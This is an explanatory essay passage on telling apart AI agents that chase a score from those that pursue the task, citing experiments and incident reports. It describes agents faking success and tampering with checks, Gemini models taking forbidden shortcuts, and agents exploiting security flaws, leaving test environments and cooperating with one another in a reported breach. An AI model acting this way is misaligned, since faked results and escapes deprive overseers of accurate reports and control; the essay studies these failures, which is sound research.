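In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had let some staff use a model trained for long tasks, then paused access after seeing kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed. It observed that persistence helps a model solve difficult problems but also gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A model that has learned to try something else whenever it gets stuck may eventually try something forbidden, whether or not its goal is a high score.

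Impossible tasks can almost distinguish an agent that uses its score as a guide from one that has it as a goal. If nobody can complete the task, an agent that wants it done gains nothing by faking success and may as well report the problem, while an agent that wants a high score still has a reason to fake it. But an agent that has merely learned never to hand in a failure also has a reason to fake success, and its transcripts might look the same as those of the agent that wants a high score.

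Suppose the greenhouse owner asks her agent to revive a dead plant, and the agent responds by tampering with the camera. She could repeat the request with one change at a time:

- If she convinces the agent that nobody will record a score, an agent that wants a high score should stop tampering.
- If she says clearly that the camera is off limits, an agent that had misunderstood her should stop.
- If she gives it an acceptable way to report that the plant is dead, a persistent agent has a way to finish.

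Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried something like the last two with the Gemini models. On three tasks with the honest route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A general reminder to report problems reduced this to 4 of 18, as did a clearer statement of the rule and an official way to report being blocked. None of the variants removed the score. Any of these changes could have corrected a misunderstanding, but the official report also counted as completing the task, so it would have satisfied an agent that wanted to pass. A reminder could also have made an agent expect someone to check its work.

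We might learn more from training records than from further tests of finished models. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a report on the company's findings, the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. If cheating together earned reward in training, the agents could have repeated it out of habit.

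Wijk and colleagues were not asked to investigate how the behaviour arose. But one OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to cooperate in some situations, which might explain why so many agents joined in and helped others to their own detriment. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour in such incidents.

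Arghal and colleagues also examined the internal activity of the model in the maze. They recovered a rough map of its surroundings and some of the moves it planned, and its actions broadly agreed with both. They argue that behaviour alone can't identify an agent's goals, because a model may fail through lack of ability or behave well for reasons of its own. Their method worked on a small grid with a visible goal, whereas many of the Hugging Face transcripts run to millions of words or word fragments and concern a scorer that was never there.
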